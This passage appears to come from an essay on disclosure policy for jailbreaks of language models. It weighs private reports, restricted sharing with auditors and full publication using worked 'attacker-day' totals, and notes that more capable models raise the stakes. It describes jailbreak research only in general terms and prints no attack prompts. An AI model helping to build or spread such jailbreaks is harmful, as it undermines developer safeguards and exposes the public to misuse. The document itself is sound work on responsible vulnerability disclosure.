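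The example also shows why researchers should tell every affected developer. Suppose a second developer's model has the same flaw, with the same number of attackers and the same repair times. The total is 120 if the researcher tells both developers, but 620 if he tells only the first and publishes after its repair, because attackers can then exploit the flaw in the second model for ten days.

These totals leave out most of the benefits of publication, such as independent checks and better research. They also assume that the developer's fix is complete. If variations of the prompt still work afterwards, publishing it in full adds risk, so it is safer to publish only the results and a general description once the fix has been made.

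Full release is easiest to justify for attacks that are already common knowledge. *Rapid Response* open-sourced all the attacks and defences in its benchmark, so other researchers can test a new defence under the same conditions and check a developer's claim that its classifier beats the published one.

Restricted sharing keeps some of this benefit for more dangerous attacks by letting auditors, but not the public, rerun the test. But researchers have to decide who qualifies, and an "established" researcher is likely to have an institution's backing, while many people who find jailbreaks work alone. The table of contents of Maple and colleagues' benchmark report lists release controls, the protection of attack details and access for auditing as separate topics. Separating them helps because researchers can give auditors everything in a benchmark without publishing any of it.

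### How capability changes the balance

Mistakes about disclosure do more harm as models become more capable. If each attacker-day did 20 times as much harm, every total in the table would be 20 times as large, but their order would be the same. Greater danger is therefore as much a reason to report a flaw quickly as to keep it from the public.

The order of the options can change if capable models also affect who can use a technique. A model that is good at programming may help a novice turn a general description into a working attack. If 50 attackers could do this instead of ten, publishing results without prompts would result in 1,500 attacker-days and become the worst choice in the table. Researchers who want to withhold an attack would then have to withhold more of the explanation.

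Hagendorff and colleagues' experiment suggests that capable models can also help attackers find jailbreaks on their own. If 20 attackers already knew the technique instead of two, a 30-day private repair would allow 600 attacker-days, more than the 500 for immediate publication. Long confidential periods therefore become harder to justify as attackers get better at finding the same flaws. Immediate publication still isn't a good idea, because a developer that can fix a flaw in ten days under public pressure could presumably do so after a private report, which would allow only 200 attacker-days.

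Some earlier arguments for openness have weakened. Zou and colleagues thought in 2023 that releasing their attacks would do little direct harm "for the time being" but expected the risks to grow. Anthropic wrote in 2024 that models did not yet pose truly catastrophic risks, so it was a good time to work on jailbreaks before more dangerous models arrived. By June 2026 Anthropic had concluded that Mythos 5 without safeguards could significantly help well-resourced groups with chemical and biological weapons. A researcher who finds a universal jailbreak of such a model can no longer justify publishing the prompt on the grounds that the model is harmless.
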